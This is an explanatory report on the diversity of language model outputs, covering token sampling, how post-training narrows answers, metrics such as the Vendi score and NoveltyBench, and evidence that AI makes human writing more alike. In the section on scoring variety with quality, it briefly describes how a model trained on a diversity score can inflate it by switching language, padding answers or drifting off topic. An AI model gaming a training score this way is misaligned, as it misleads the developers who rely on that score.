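# Diversity in language model outputs: sampling methods, single-model diversity tuning and persona prompting

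## How a language model produces an answer, and why the next one is often the same

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People often ask them for things that have no single right answer, such as a name for a café, a short story or a list of research ideas. The diversity of a model's outputs is how much its answers to one such request differ from each other, and in current models it tends to be low. A model asked the same open question many times mostly gives similar answers, and models from other companies often give similar answers too.

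When asked to name a random city in the world, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly always answers "Valparaíso, Chile" (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, *Sampling More, Getting Less*, 2026). Different models also tend to give the same answer as one another when asked for a metaphor about time. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) put that request to 25 models, 50 times each, and the largest group of answers compared time to a river. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) tried 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the 750 answers made the same comparison. Valparaíso and the river are both good answers, and a person who asks only once cannot notice how often they recur.

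### One token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are close to whole words, while words in other languages break into smaller pieces. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

When a user types a question, the software places a block of standing instructions, the system prompt, in front of it and splits the whole text into tokens. A neural network processes the tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the textbook's simplified example, after the words "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, so "all" would come up in about 44 runs out of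 100. It adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. If the token was "all", the next probabilities are .77 for "the", .17 for "your", .04 for "our" and .02 for "of". This repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end of the answer.

The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities. The continuation "all the" has a probability of .44 × .77, or about .34, and "all your" has .44 × .17, or about .07. The product becomes very small over a long answer. If every token in a 200-token answer had a probability of .9, fewer than one run in a billion would reproduce that exact text.

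Answers can repeat an idea without repeating its wording, because many different texts can express the same idea and its probability is the sum of theirs. Suppose that after the words "Time is a" the token "river" has a probability of .8. About eight in ten of the answers that open this way will then compare time to a river, whatever tokens follow. Often a few tokens determine what an answer is about, and the rest determine only how it is phrased. A model can therefore produce fifty texts that have no sentence in common but nearly all express the same idea.

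Running the same prompt in a new conversation starts the model from the same probabilities as before. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while people use it, and the new conversation contains no trace of the earlier answer, so the second answer isn't adjusted to differ from the first. Each draw is random in the way that throws of a loaded die are random, with some answers more likely than others. Including the word "random" in the request doesn't help much. It is only more context, which shifts the probabilities of the city names towards whatever training has linked with such requests, and the resulting probabilities need not be even.

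### How training sets the probabilities

Developers set these probabilities in stages. Most companies keep the details private, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data and the intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3*. This makes the models a convenient example and useful for research on diversity, since anyone can compare the same model before and after each stage.

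Developers first train a base model to predict the next token throughout an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, adjusting the weights after each prediction to make the actual next token more probable. Olmo 3 was trained this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and then in a shorter run on long documents. A base model can continue almost any kind of text, but it does not reliably follow instructions. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced another request of the same kind, "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." That is a reasonable guess at what might follow such a line on a web page. Base models are no longer trained purely on web text, though. The Olmo team deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning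 into the second batch of data to prepare the model for later training.

All training after the base model is called post-training, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts and pair them with the answers they want, such as a film comment with the label "Negative", or a Spanish sentence with its English translation. The model again learns to predict the next token, but only from the tokens of the answer. People or other models can write the answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) that the Olmo 3 variant that reasons at length before answering learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

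Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. A person or another model marks one answer as better, and training makes that answer more probable and the other less so. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, this gives the model examples of what to avoid. The judgement is relative, so the preferred answer can still be false. In one pair that the textbook reprints, the question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The preferred answer falsely states that in the US all bottled processed foods are called smoothies, and the rejected one is a bare "Yes". *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of such methods, separates two ways of using the pairs. The older approach first trains a reward model to imitate the judgements, then optimises the language model against its scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model's probabilities without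 a reward model. Olmo 3's reasoning variant was trained with DPO on roughly 200,000 pairs.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and each one receives a reward. A reward model may assign the rewards, as in the older form of preference tuning, but recent systems often use an automatic check. A program can compare the result of a mathematics problem with the known solution, or confirm that an essay has more than 30 sentences and contains three required words. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, draws a group of answers to the same prompt, computes their average reward, and raises the probability of those that scored above it. Olmo 3's developers used a variation of GRPO, with about 105,000 prompts for the reasoning version. They also released models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without the two steps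 in between.

These later stages use a tiny fraction of the text used to train the base model, yet they turn a program that continues documents into an assistant. They also remove much of the variety, for reasons that differ by stage. Outsiders often cannot check this for the most widely used models, because companies seldom release the base models they were built from.

### Comparing answers by meaning

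Two answers can express the same idea in different sentences, so studying repetition requires a way to compare meanings. The usual tool is the embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. The idea comes from language models, which begin by turning each token into such a list. The numbers give a position in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where things with similar meanings are close together. For example, "sweet" is closer to "honey" and "candy" than to "soup".

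Separate embedding models assign positions to whole sentences and paragraphs. Researchers run every answer through one of these models and measure how close the resulting positions are. "Time is a river" should land near "the hours flow past like a stream". Closeness is an imperfect sign of a shared idea, because two answers to the same prompt also share a topic and often a format.

### Separate runs and lists

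Suppose someone wants five jokes about coffee and asks for one joke in each of five new conversations. This is parallel sampling, in which no run has access to the text of the others. If one joke has a probability of .7, three or four of the five answers will typically be that joke. Zhang, Yu and colleagues give a real example, in which Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all return the same joke about coffee.

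A user can instead ask for five jokes in one prompt, which is called list prompting. This changes the probabilities after the first joke, because the model is then continuing a text that already contains that joke, and an exact repeat is unlikely in a list of five. According to *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), which concerns questions open to several readings, the main advantage of writing the alternatives in one run is that each new one takes account of those before it, which encourages the model to explore different interpretations. *Verbalized Sampling* uses a variant that also has the model state how likely each answer is, with the prompt "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities".

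Some methods fall between the two basic ones or combine them. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) describes an iterative procedure, in which the user requests one answer at a time and includes all the earlier answers in each new prompt. For its list-prompting comparison, *Gacha Decoding* (2026) requests several lists in separate calls and pools the results. For example, twenty jokes in lists of five take four calls. Because the model writes each list without seeing the others, the four lists may well open with the same joke. The length of the list was critical to how well the method did.

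List prompting makes it harder to estimate how likely a model is to give a particular answer. Five separate runs are independent, so the share that return a given joke is an estimate of its probability. The items in a list depend on each other, so counting them reveals little about what the model would produce if asked once.

### Three kinds of sameness

Jiang and colleagues distinguish repetition within one model from similarity between models. GPT-5.5's repeated answer of Valparaíso is an example of the first kind, and other models also repeat particular answers. According to a forum post, *training language models for controlled stochasticity 2*, Gemma-3 names one of four cities 75% of the time when asked for a city, and Qwen3 answers Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday.

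The river example illustrates similarity between models. This similarity can extend to wording. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. Similarity between models and repetition within a single model can occur separately. If ten models each returned only one city, but no two returned the same one, their combined answers would be varied even though each model repeated itself. Combining ten models would add no variety if each spread its answers over the same four cities.

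Repetition within a single text is a different problem. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) gives an example in which a small base model writes the same sentence about the "aestheticization of art" over and over, and calls this mode collapse. Work on diversity normally uses that term for a model whose answers are concentrated on a few of the many good ones available. Each of those answers may be excellent, whereas a looping text is a bad answer by itself. Looping has its own causes and remedies, and this report does not cover it.

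### Where one can intervene

There are three ways to get more varied answers. The first is to change the sampling, either by altering how the software chooses a token from the probabilities or by generating many answers and keeping a varied selection. The second is to change the training so that the probabilities are spread over more of the good answers, which requires access to the weights. The third is to change the prompt, for instance by asking for a list or asking the model to answer as a described person, which any user can do.

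## What counts as a diverse set of answers, and how it is measured

Researchers need a definition of "different" and a way to measure it before they can tell whether a change to the sampling, training or prompt makes a model's answers more varied. Several definitions are in use, and the same set of answers can be varied under one definition and repetitive under another.

Lexical diversity is variety in words and phrases, and semantic diversity is variety in meaning. Sixteen metaphors that all compare time to a river, each in different words, have high lexical diversity but low semantic diversity. Karouzos and colleagues found that on open-ended tasks, Olmo 3's wording grew more varied during post-training while its meanings narrowed. Variety in substance is not always useful, as when a model attempts one arithmetic problem sixteen times and gives sixteen different wrong numbers.

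Logical diversity concerns whether the answers contradict each other. "The café should open at seven" and "The café should stay shut until nine" share a topic and much of their wording, but they cannot both be right.

Functional diversity counts only differences that matter to the person who asked. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By this rule, two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same answer. Computer programs allow a stricter test. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats two programs as the same if they return identical outputs on a fixed set of test inputs, even if they share little code.

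Coverage is the share of possible good answers, or of possible views, that a set includes. Measuring it directly requires a list of those possibilities. Such a list exists for the days of the week, but not for short stories.

### Scoring words, meanings and claims

The simplest scores count word sequences. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain six two-word sequences between them, of which four are distinct, so the pair scores 4/6, or 0.67. This ratio tends to fall as texts get longer, because common phrases recur in any long text. Karouzos and colleagues therefore use a corrected score:

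U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

Here U is the number of distinct sequences, T is the total number, and V is the size of the model's vocabulary. The denominator is the average number of distinct items in T random draws from V possible items. With a vocabulary of 50,000, it is about 1,961 for 2,000 draws and about 16,500 for 20,000, so a longer text needs a smaller proportion of distinct sequences to get the same score.

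The usual measure of semantic diversity is the mean pairwise distance between the answers' embeddings. The distance between two answers is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The score is the average distance over all pairs, so it is 0 when all the embeddings point in the same direction.

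Logical scores use a classifier that estimates whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. "She adopted a spaniel" entails "She adopted a dog", but not the reverse. Suppose the classifier gives entailment a probability of 0.9 and contradiction 0 in the first direction, and 0.3 and 0.1 in the other. Subtracting contradiction from entailment gives 0.9 and 0.2, which average 0.55, so the pair's distance is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. The score is the average distance over all pairs. It is near 0 when the answers imply one another, near 1 when they are logically unrelated, and above 1 when they mostly contradict one another. These classifiers learn from single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues compare the first sentence of one answer with the first of the other, the second with the second, and so on. Two answers that make the same points in a different order can therefore look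 unrelated.

The semantic and logical scores can differ for the same answers. When Karouzos and colleagues made Olmo 3's reasoning variant skip its reasoning on school mathematics problems, the semantic score (mean pairwise distance) hardly changed, but the logical score rose from 0.70 to 0.87. Accuracy fell by 18 points, and most of the new variety was in the mistakes.

### Counting distinct answers

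When each answer has an obvious label, such as the person it names, you can measure diversity by counting the distinct labels. *NoveltyBench* shows five replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o to a request for one winner of the Fields Medal, a major prize in mathematics. Four name Maryam Mirzakhani and one names Terence Tao, for two distinct answers. Eight people gave seven distinct answers to the same request.

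A plain count of labels doesn't reflect how evenly the answers are spread, but entropy does. It is the sum of −p × log p over the labels, where p is the share of answers with that label. Taking the exponential turns it back into a count, the "effective number" of labels. GPT-4o's shares of 0.8 and 0.2 give about 1.65, while the eight people's answers give about 6.7.

The effective number can be low even when coverage is complete. Suppose a model names Wednesday 80% of the time when asked for a day of the week and splits the remaining 20% evenly among the other six days. With enough runs it reaches all seven days, but its effective number is only about 2.4. Banayeeanzade and colleagues divide the effective number by the number of valid answers, here seven, to get a score between 0 and 1.

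Stories and advice have no labels to group them by, so measuring their diversity requires a rule for which answers count as the same. One option is to call an answer a duplicate if the distance between its embedding and that of an earlier answer is below a threshold. The result depends heavily on the threshold. *COD3s* (Weir, Sedoc and Van Durme, 2020) applied several thresholds to sets of ten sentences randomly sampled from a model. The average set contained 9.86 distinct sentences at a threshold of 0.25 and 3.47 at 0.75.

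*NoveltyBench* measures how many functionally different answers a model gives to the same prompt. The model answers each prompt ten times in separate runs, and a classifier trained on people's judgements of functional equivalence sorts the answers into groups. The classifier compares each new answer with a random member of every existing group, and the answer joins the first group that matches or starts a new one if none does. The model's score is the average number of groups per prompt. The benchmark has 1,100 prompts, of which the researchers wrote 100 and took 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 groups and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76. The most varied of the 20 models was one of the smallest, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, with 6.74. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

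### The Vendi score

The Vendi score gives an effective number without labels. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) borrows the idea from ecology, where the exponential of entropy measures the effective number of species in a population. The calculation starts with an n × n matrix of the similarities between the n answers, with 1s on the diagonal. Dividing every entry by n gives a matrix whose n eigenvalues add up to 1. Each eigenvalue is roughly the share of the set that lies along one independent direction of meaning. The Vendi score is the exponential of the entropy of these eigenvalues.

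Four answers are enough to show how the measure behaves. In this example, identical answers have a similarity of 1 and unrelated answers have a similarity of 0.

| Four answers | Non-zero eigenvalues | Vendi score | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three identical, one unrelated | 0.75, 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| Two identical pairs, unrelated to each other | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
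| All unrelated | 0.25 four times | 4 | 1 |

In the third row, four answers form six pairs. Two pairs have a distance of 0 and four have a distance of 1, so the mean is 4/6. The Vendi score of 2 is easier to interpret, because the set contains two distinct answers. The score also accounts for partial similarity. Two answers with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, and count as 1.75 answers.

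The mean pairwise distance also becomes less sensitive as variety grows. If sixteen answers are split into equal groups of identical answers, it is 0.53 with two groups, 0.80 with four, 0.93 with eight and 1 with sixteen. Going from eight different answers to sixteen raises it by only 0.07, whereas the Vendi score doubles at each step.

Mean pairwise distance and the Vendi score can both rank a less diverse set above a more diverse one. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, place sixteen points in a square. Piling four on each corner gives a mean distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while spreading them evenly over the square gives 0.71. A model trained to maximise the mean could therefore learn to give a few extreme answers and nothing between them. In an example with three points on a circle, moving one point further from both of the others lowers the Vendi score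 from 1.941 to 1.916. Part of the reason is that the score is computed from eigenvalues, which do not distinguish a direction from its opposite, so two answers with a cosine similarity of −1 would count as one.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova require a diversity measure to rise whenever the distance between two items grows, fall when a duplicate replaces a different item, and change smoothly. None of the measures they examined met all three conditions. They constructed two that do, but both take too long to compute in practice. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) proposes another measure designed around these conditions, and shows that the Vendi score can also fall as a distance grows under a different similarity function that is never negative.

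These counterexamples are small and artificial, so the measures also need testing on real text. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures on simulated points and on sentences from Wikipedia. They varied the number of topics, the evenness of the spread across topics and the distance between topics, one at a time, and checked whether each measure ranked the resulting sets correctly. Mean pairwise distance, the most common choice, did reasonably well on the simulated points, but its average correlation with the correct order roughly halved on real sentences, and they advise against using it. For general use they recommend graph entropy, which treats the answers as a network and measures its structure, then the Vendi score. No measure reliably tracked all three properties on real text. Each set held 10,000 single sentences, whereas studies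 of language models usually compare ten to a hundred longer answers, so the ranking may not hold for them.

### Scoring variety together with quality

Random strings of characters would score very high on most of these measures, so a diversity score means little without a measure of quality. The problem also arises with ordinary text. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found that scores based on wording were accurate when the answers were good but fell below 40% accuracy on low-quality sets, while scores based on meaning remained accurate.

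*NoveltyBench* combines the two in a second score, called utility. It imagines a user who reads one answer after another and has an 80% chance of asking for the next one each time. A reward model rates each answer from 1 to 10, and an answer that repeats an earlier group earns nothing:

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) × the sum of p^(i−1) × (quality of answer i, if it is new)

Here p is 0.8 and k is the number of answers, usually ten. If all ten answers are different and each is rated 8, the utility is 8. If all ten are the same, only the first counts and the utility is 1.79. Replacing one repeat with a different answer, also rated 8, raises the utility to 3.23 if the new answer comes second, but only to 2.03 if it comes tenth, since few users would read that far.

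The models rank differently by utility than by number of distinct answers. Llama 3.2 1B had by far the most distinct answers but a utility of 2.81, below GPT-4o's 3.27. Google's small Gemma 2 2B had the best utility, 4.63, and averaged 5.66 distinct answers.

Shypula and colleagues gave models 108 programming tasks that specify the form of the input but not what the program should do, and sampled 32 programs per task. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something on every test. Their score, effective semantic diversity, is the number of distinct behaviors among the valid programs, divided by 32. Four valid programs that all behave differently score 0.125, while thirty valid programs with eight distinct behaviors score 0.25, even though most of the thirty are repeats.

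This adjustment reversed the main comparison. Base models looked more diverse by embedding distance than models with preference tuning or reinforcement learning, but the tuned models were more diverse by effective semantic diversity, both on programs and on 100 creative writing prompts. The preference-tuned models' advantage on programs came from producing many more valid ones, though these were more repetitive than the valid programs from models with only supervised fine-tuning. A tuned model is therefore the better choice for getting as many usable programs as possible from 32 attempts, but the result doesn't show that tuning made its ideas more varied.

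Shypula and colleagues also use a version of this formula that compares answers in pairs. For programs, it counts a valid program paired with an invalid one as completely different. A model that wrote the same working program 16 times and failed the other 16 times would therefore score about 0.52, while one that wrote that program all 32 times would score 0. Their version for stories avoids this problem by multiplying the distance between two stories by the quality of both.

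For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues use a simpler method. They compute the same embedding distance over all sixteen answers and over only the correct ones, and attribute the difference to the variety of errors.

A quality condition matters most when a diversity score becomes a training target. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which describes a training method, lists ways a model can raise such a score without producing more ideas, including switching language, padding its answers and drifting off topic. The method credits an answer for being different only if its quality is above a threshold. It also replaces the average distance between answers with the distance to the nearest other answer, so that one unusual answer cannot make five near-copies look varied.

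### Agreement with human readers

Similarity scores from embeddings match human ratings of sentence pairs fairly well. Weir and colleagues report a correlation of 0.863 between their scores and human ratings on a standard test. Measuring the diversity of a whole set of answers is harder. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) asked people to write sets of replies whose content varied either a lot or a little, and to vary the wording in both cases. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) report in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* that this study found a notable gap between automatic scores and human judgement. It also found that people struggle to judge sets of more than ten sentences, so human ratings are an imperfect standard too.

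Zhang, Diddee and colleagues found that standard similarity scores, including BLEU, which compares wording, and BERTScore, which uses embeddings, diverged from human labels of whether two answers are functionally the same. Their own classifier did better but still misjudged at least a fifth of 100 test pairs. The paper's main text gives its accuracy as 79%, and the appendix gives 71%. One error can split a group of equivalent answers in two or merge two groups, so the published counts are more useful for comparing models than as exact numbers of ideas.

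The choice of embedding model can also change the result. Su and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia test with other embedding models. With one, mean pairwise distance tracked the evenness of topics well but not their number, and with another it tracked both reasonably well. An embedding model built to capture writing style could not measure variety of meaning at all. When scores share an embedding, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate, as Karouzos and colleagues point out about their own Vendi scores and mean distances.

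Many studies now ask a language model to judge whether answers differ. Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rate stories for quality and for how much their themes overlapped. They used programs for their main experiments partly to avoid relying on such judges. They noted that little research had tested how robust these judges are, and that a weaker model may grade a stronger one. A judge that misses subtle differences between answers will underestimate their diversity.

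### Spread and viewpoints

All these scores measure how far apart the answers are, but they don't show which answers are missing, and that can matter more on contested questions. Suppose we ask a model sixteen times whether a city should ban cars from its centre. It could argue for the ban every time, citing clean air in one answer and safety, noise or shop revenue in others. The embeddings would spread out and the count of distinct arguments would be high, yet the case against the ban would never appear. Another model might write eight short answers in favour and eight against, in nearly the same words. Its semantic spread would be small even though it covers both sides.

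Karouzos and colleagues call the first property distributional diversity and the second representational diversity, and say their measurements capture only the first. A logical score comes closer to measuring the second because it detects contradictions, but it can't be used to determine their cause. On a set of prompts about values and controversial topics, Olmo 3's reasoning variant scored above 1, meaning its answers contradicted one another on balance. The researchers could not tell whether the model was expressing several positions or was inconsistent.

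Checking a set of answers for missing viewpoints requires a list of views from another source, such as the positions in a public debate or the replies to a survey. One can then label each answer by the position it takes and compute coverage as for the days of the week. Covering every view is a weaker requirement than matching how common each view is in a population, which needs data on that population.

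## When varied answers are worth having

Varied answers are worth having when a request has several good answers, someone receives more than one answer to it, a different answer adds something a repeat would not, and this gain is larger than any loss of reliability. If any of these conditions fails, repetition is harmless or even welcome, as in arithmetic, where each problem has one correct answer.

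### Requests with several good answers

Open-ended requests are common. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 37,426 short English queries that people had sent to GPT-4 by whether they allow one valid answer or several. This gave 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 closed ones. Of the open-ended queries, 58% asked for creative content and 15% asked for ideas, and some queries counted in more than one category. The selection excluded long messages and multi-turn conversations, so the three-to-one ratio does not describe chatbot use as a whole.

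One objection is that "several good answers" covers very different situations, and that a general push for variety damages some of them. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, divide requests into eight types, each with its own kind of useful difference:

| Type of request | Example | Useful difference between answers |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
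| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | Another correct country |
| Random choice | The roll of an imaginary die | Another number |
| Problem with a checkable solution | The number of divisors of 196 | Another method, same result |
| Practical problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | Another solution |
| Factual explanation | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Another factual perspective |
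| Creative writing | A riddle | Another theme, tone or structure |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | Another view |

Every answer about 196 should arrive at nine divisors, but one could list them and another could start from the prime factors.

These types seem to match what people already regard as different. In a small study, 11 people judged 105 pairs of answers using definitions of each type, and 11 others judged the same pairs without the definitions. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90. The study left out mathematics because the participants lacked the training to judge it.

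Jain and colleagues drew five answers to each of 344 prompts from five models. They tried general requests for diversity and higher temperatures, which make unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. On questions with one correct answer, both produced about two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong. Their method has the model classify the request, then adds an instruction describing the useful kind of difference. With it, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet returned to giving one answer on these questions. On mathematics problems, it produced two or three solution strategies, which the general requests had not done.

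### Who receives more than one answer

Most people ask once and read one answer. A café owner who asks for a name and gets a good one loses nothing if the model would suggest the same name again, so variety has no benefit for that owner alone.

Varied answers are useful to a user who wants options to choose from. They are also useful to a program that samples the same model repeatedly, for example to take a vote among the answers, keep the best one, or collect varied solutions for training the model further. Researchers who use a model to simulate survey respondents also need more than one view.

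Repetition can also matter when many people each ask once, because some answers, such as a name for a café, lose value as others receive them too. On contested questions, the concern is fairness. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) argues that where people's values differ, uniform outputs inevitably favour one part of the range.

A sceptic can reply that identical suggestions could still lead to varied results, because people choose which suggestions to use and add their own ideas. The experiments on AI-assisted writing described below provide evidence on whether this happens.

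### Five tries and a vote

Voting shows most clearly why a different answer can be worth more than a repeat. Suppose a program puts a question with one right answer to a model five times and accepts whatever answer at least three of the tries share. Each try is right 60% of the time. If the tries are independent, the chance that three or more are right is:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

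If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, a majority vote over five independent tries is right 68% of the time, and a vote over eleven is right 75% of the time. If the five tries are always identical, the vote is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single try. If they were identical half the time and independent the other half, the vote would be right about 64% of the time. Real models fall somewhere between fully independent and identical tries, and post-training affects where.

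When a question has one right answer, voting over several tries works because the tries tend not to make the same mistakes. Each try also has to be accurate enough. At 40% accuracy, five independent tries produce a right majority only 32% of the time, which is worse than asking once. Even without a majority, the most common answer could still be right if the mistakes were scattered over many different wrong answers.

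The gain is much larger when someone can recognise a good answer. If the same five independent tries each have a 60% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 99%. A programmer who can run tests on five programs gets nearly all of that benefit, as long as the programs don't all fail in the same way. If nobody can tell which answer is right, voting still helps, but by less.

### How similar the answers are in practice

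Language models often give similar answers to open-ended questions. The largest study of this, by Jiang and colleagues, covers more than 70 models and reports 25 of them in detail. Each model answered 100 open-ended queries 50 times each. In 79% of model-query pairs, the average embedding similarity between the model's own answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen gave the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

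A shared prompt raises the similarity between answers even when their ideas differ, so answers to unrelated prompts, which had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, are a poor baseline for judging a score of 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them were above 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas. In the original study's data the share above 0.8 was 61%, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Those answers were still more similar than the shared prompt would explain, but the excess is far smaller than it appears in a comparison with unrelated prompts.

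They also re-examined the claim that metaphors about time fall into two groups, rivers and weavers. In answers from 43 of the original models, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The rest contained many rarer comparisons. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tested.

The evidence for similarity between models has a related weakness. Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to each query and found that the 50 most alike came from about eight models on average. They would come from one model if every model had its own distinct answers, and from about 22 if it made no difference which model had written an answer. Eight is closer to one than to 22, and nobody has established what the number would be for 25 truly varied writers.

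A comparison with people would be more informative, because time as a river is an ancient metaphor and people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but discarded the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes a comparison on different tasks, in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave 22 chatbots and 102 people the same verbal creativity tests, such as listing unusual uses for an object. Individual chatbots did as well as the average person or slightly better on most tests, but the chatbots' answers were significantly more alike than the people's. This is good evidence of similarity between models, but only on short psychological tests, which are very different from the requests that people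 send to chatbots.

### How automatic raters treat answers that divide people

Repetition may persist partly because the systems that score answers during training give one good answer a higher score than another that people like equally. To test for this, Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements on 50 prompts. For each prompt, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs of answers. People often disagreed about which answer in a pair was better.

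The researchers then compared people's average ratings with three automatic measures: how predictable an answer was to each of 56 language models, the scores of six reward models, and the ratings of four language models acting as judges. These measures tracked the human averages less closely when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. A reward model that scores two equally liked answers differently will train a language model to favour one of them for no good reason.

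Some of this drop is statistical. When the human averages are close together, most of the differences between them are noise, so any rater, including another group of people, would match them less well. The result shows that automatic scores are a poor guide to small differences in quality. Finding out whether people do better would require testing how well one group of people predicts another group's averages on the same answers.

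### Effects on people's writing

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran a randomised experiment on what happens when many people draw on one model. They asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in a jungle or on another planet. One group worked alone, a second could request one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. About 88% of those who could request an idea did so. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had used GPT-4.

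Access to five ideas raised the stories' novelty ratings by 8.1% and their usefulness ratings by 9.0% compared with the group that worked alone. Usefulness covered how suitable and publishable a story was. The gains went mostly to writers who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand, while the highest scorers gained almost nothing. The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, the similarity between a story and the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and by 0.72 points with five. These increases are small in absolute terms, but the scores in the unaided group spanned only 8.1 points.

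Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, since each writer does better by using the model while the collection of stories becomes narrower. A literature review, *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, similarly describes AI as both an equaliser and a homogeniser of creative work. Doshi and Hauser's results may not generalise fully to other ways of using a model. In their study, GPT-4 received the same fixed prompt for every writer with the same topic, and writers could not reword it or converse with the model. People who write their own prompts may well get more varied ideas. The stories were also limited to eight sentences, which left writers little room to depart from a suggestion.

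Later experiments support this. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies comparing people working with and without generative AI, and found a small increase in similarity with AI. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same analysis, reports the increase as about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.334). If similarity follows a bell curve, the average piece made with AI is more like the others in its group than about 63% of pieces made without AI are like theirs. The effect was strongest when people sought ideas for a specific problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in very open exercises. A few studies also gave people new tasks after they had stopped using AI, and the similarity persisted. Dolan reports that the researchers consider this finding preliminary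 because so few studies tested it.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker on causes, because nobody assigned people at random to use AI. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues (2026) studied more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, news articles, academic papers and political speeches. According to *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (Scimex, 2026), variation in writing fell sharply when ChatGPT appeared, and greater use of language models went along with further declines. Many other things changed over those years, so the timing is suggestive at best.

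The widely reported 21–50% drop in variation comes from a separate experiment in the same project. According to *Artificial intelligence* (Nature Asia, 2026), a press release on the research, the team had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite thousands of human-written texts, and variation in the complexity of the writing fell by that much. The experiment shows that rewriting caused the drop, but it doesn't show that writing in general has become up to 50% less varied. The rewriting mostly preserved meaning, with 87% of the rewritten texts scoring above 0.95 for similarity to the original. Programs that infer an author's personal traits from text were on average six percentage points less accurate on the rewritten versions.

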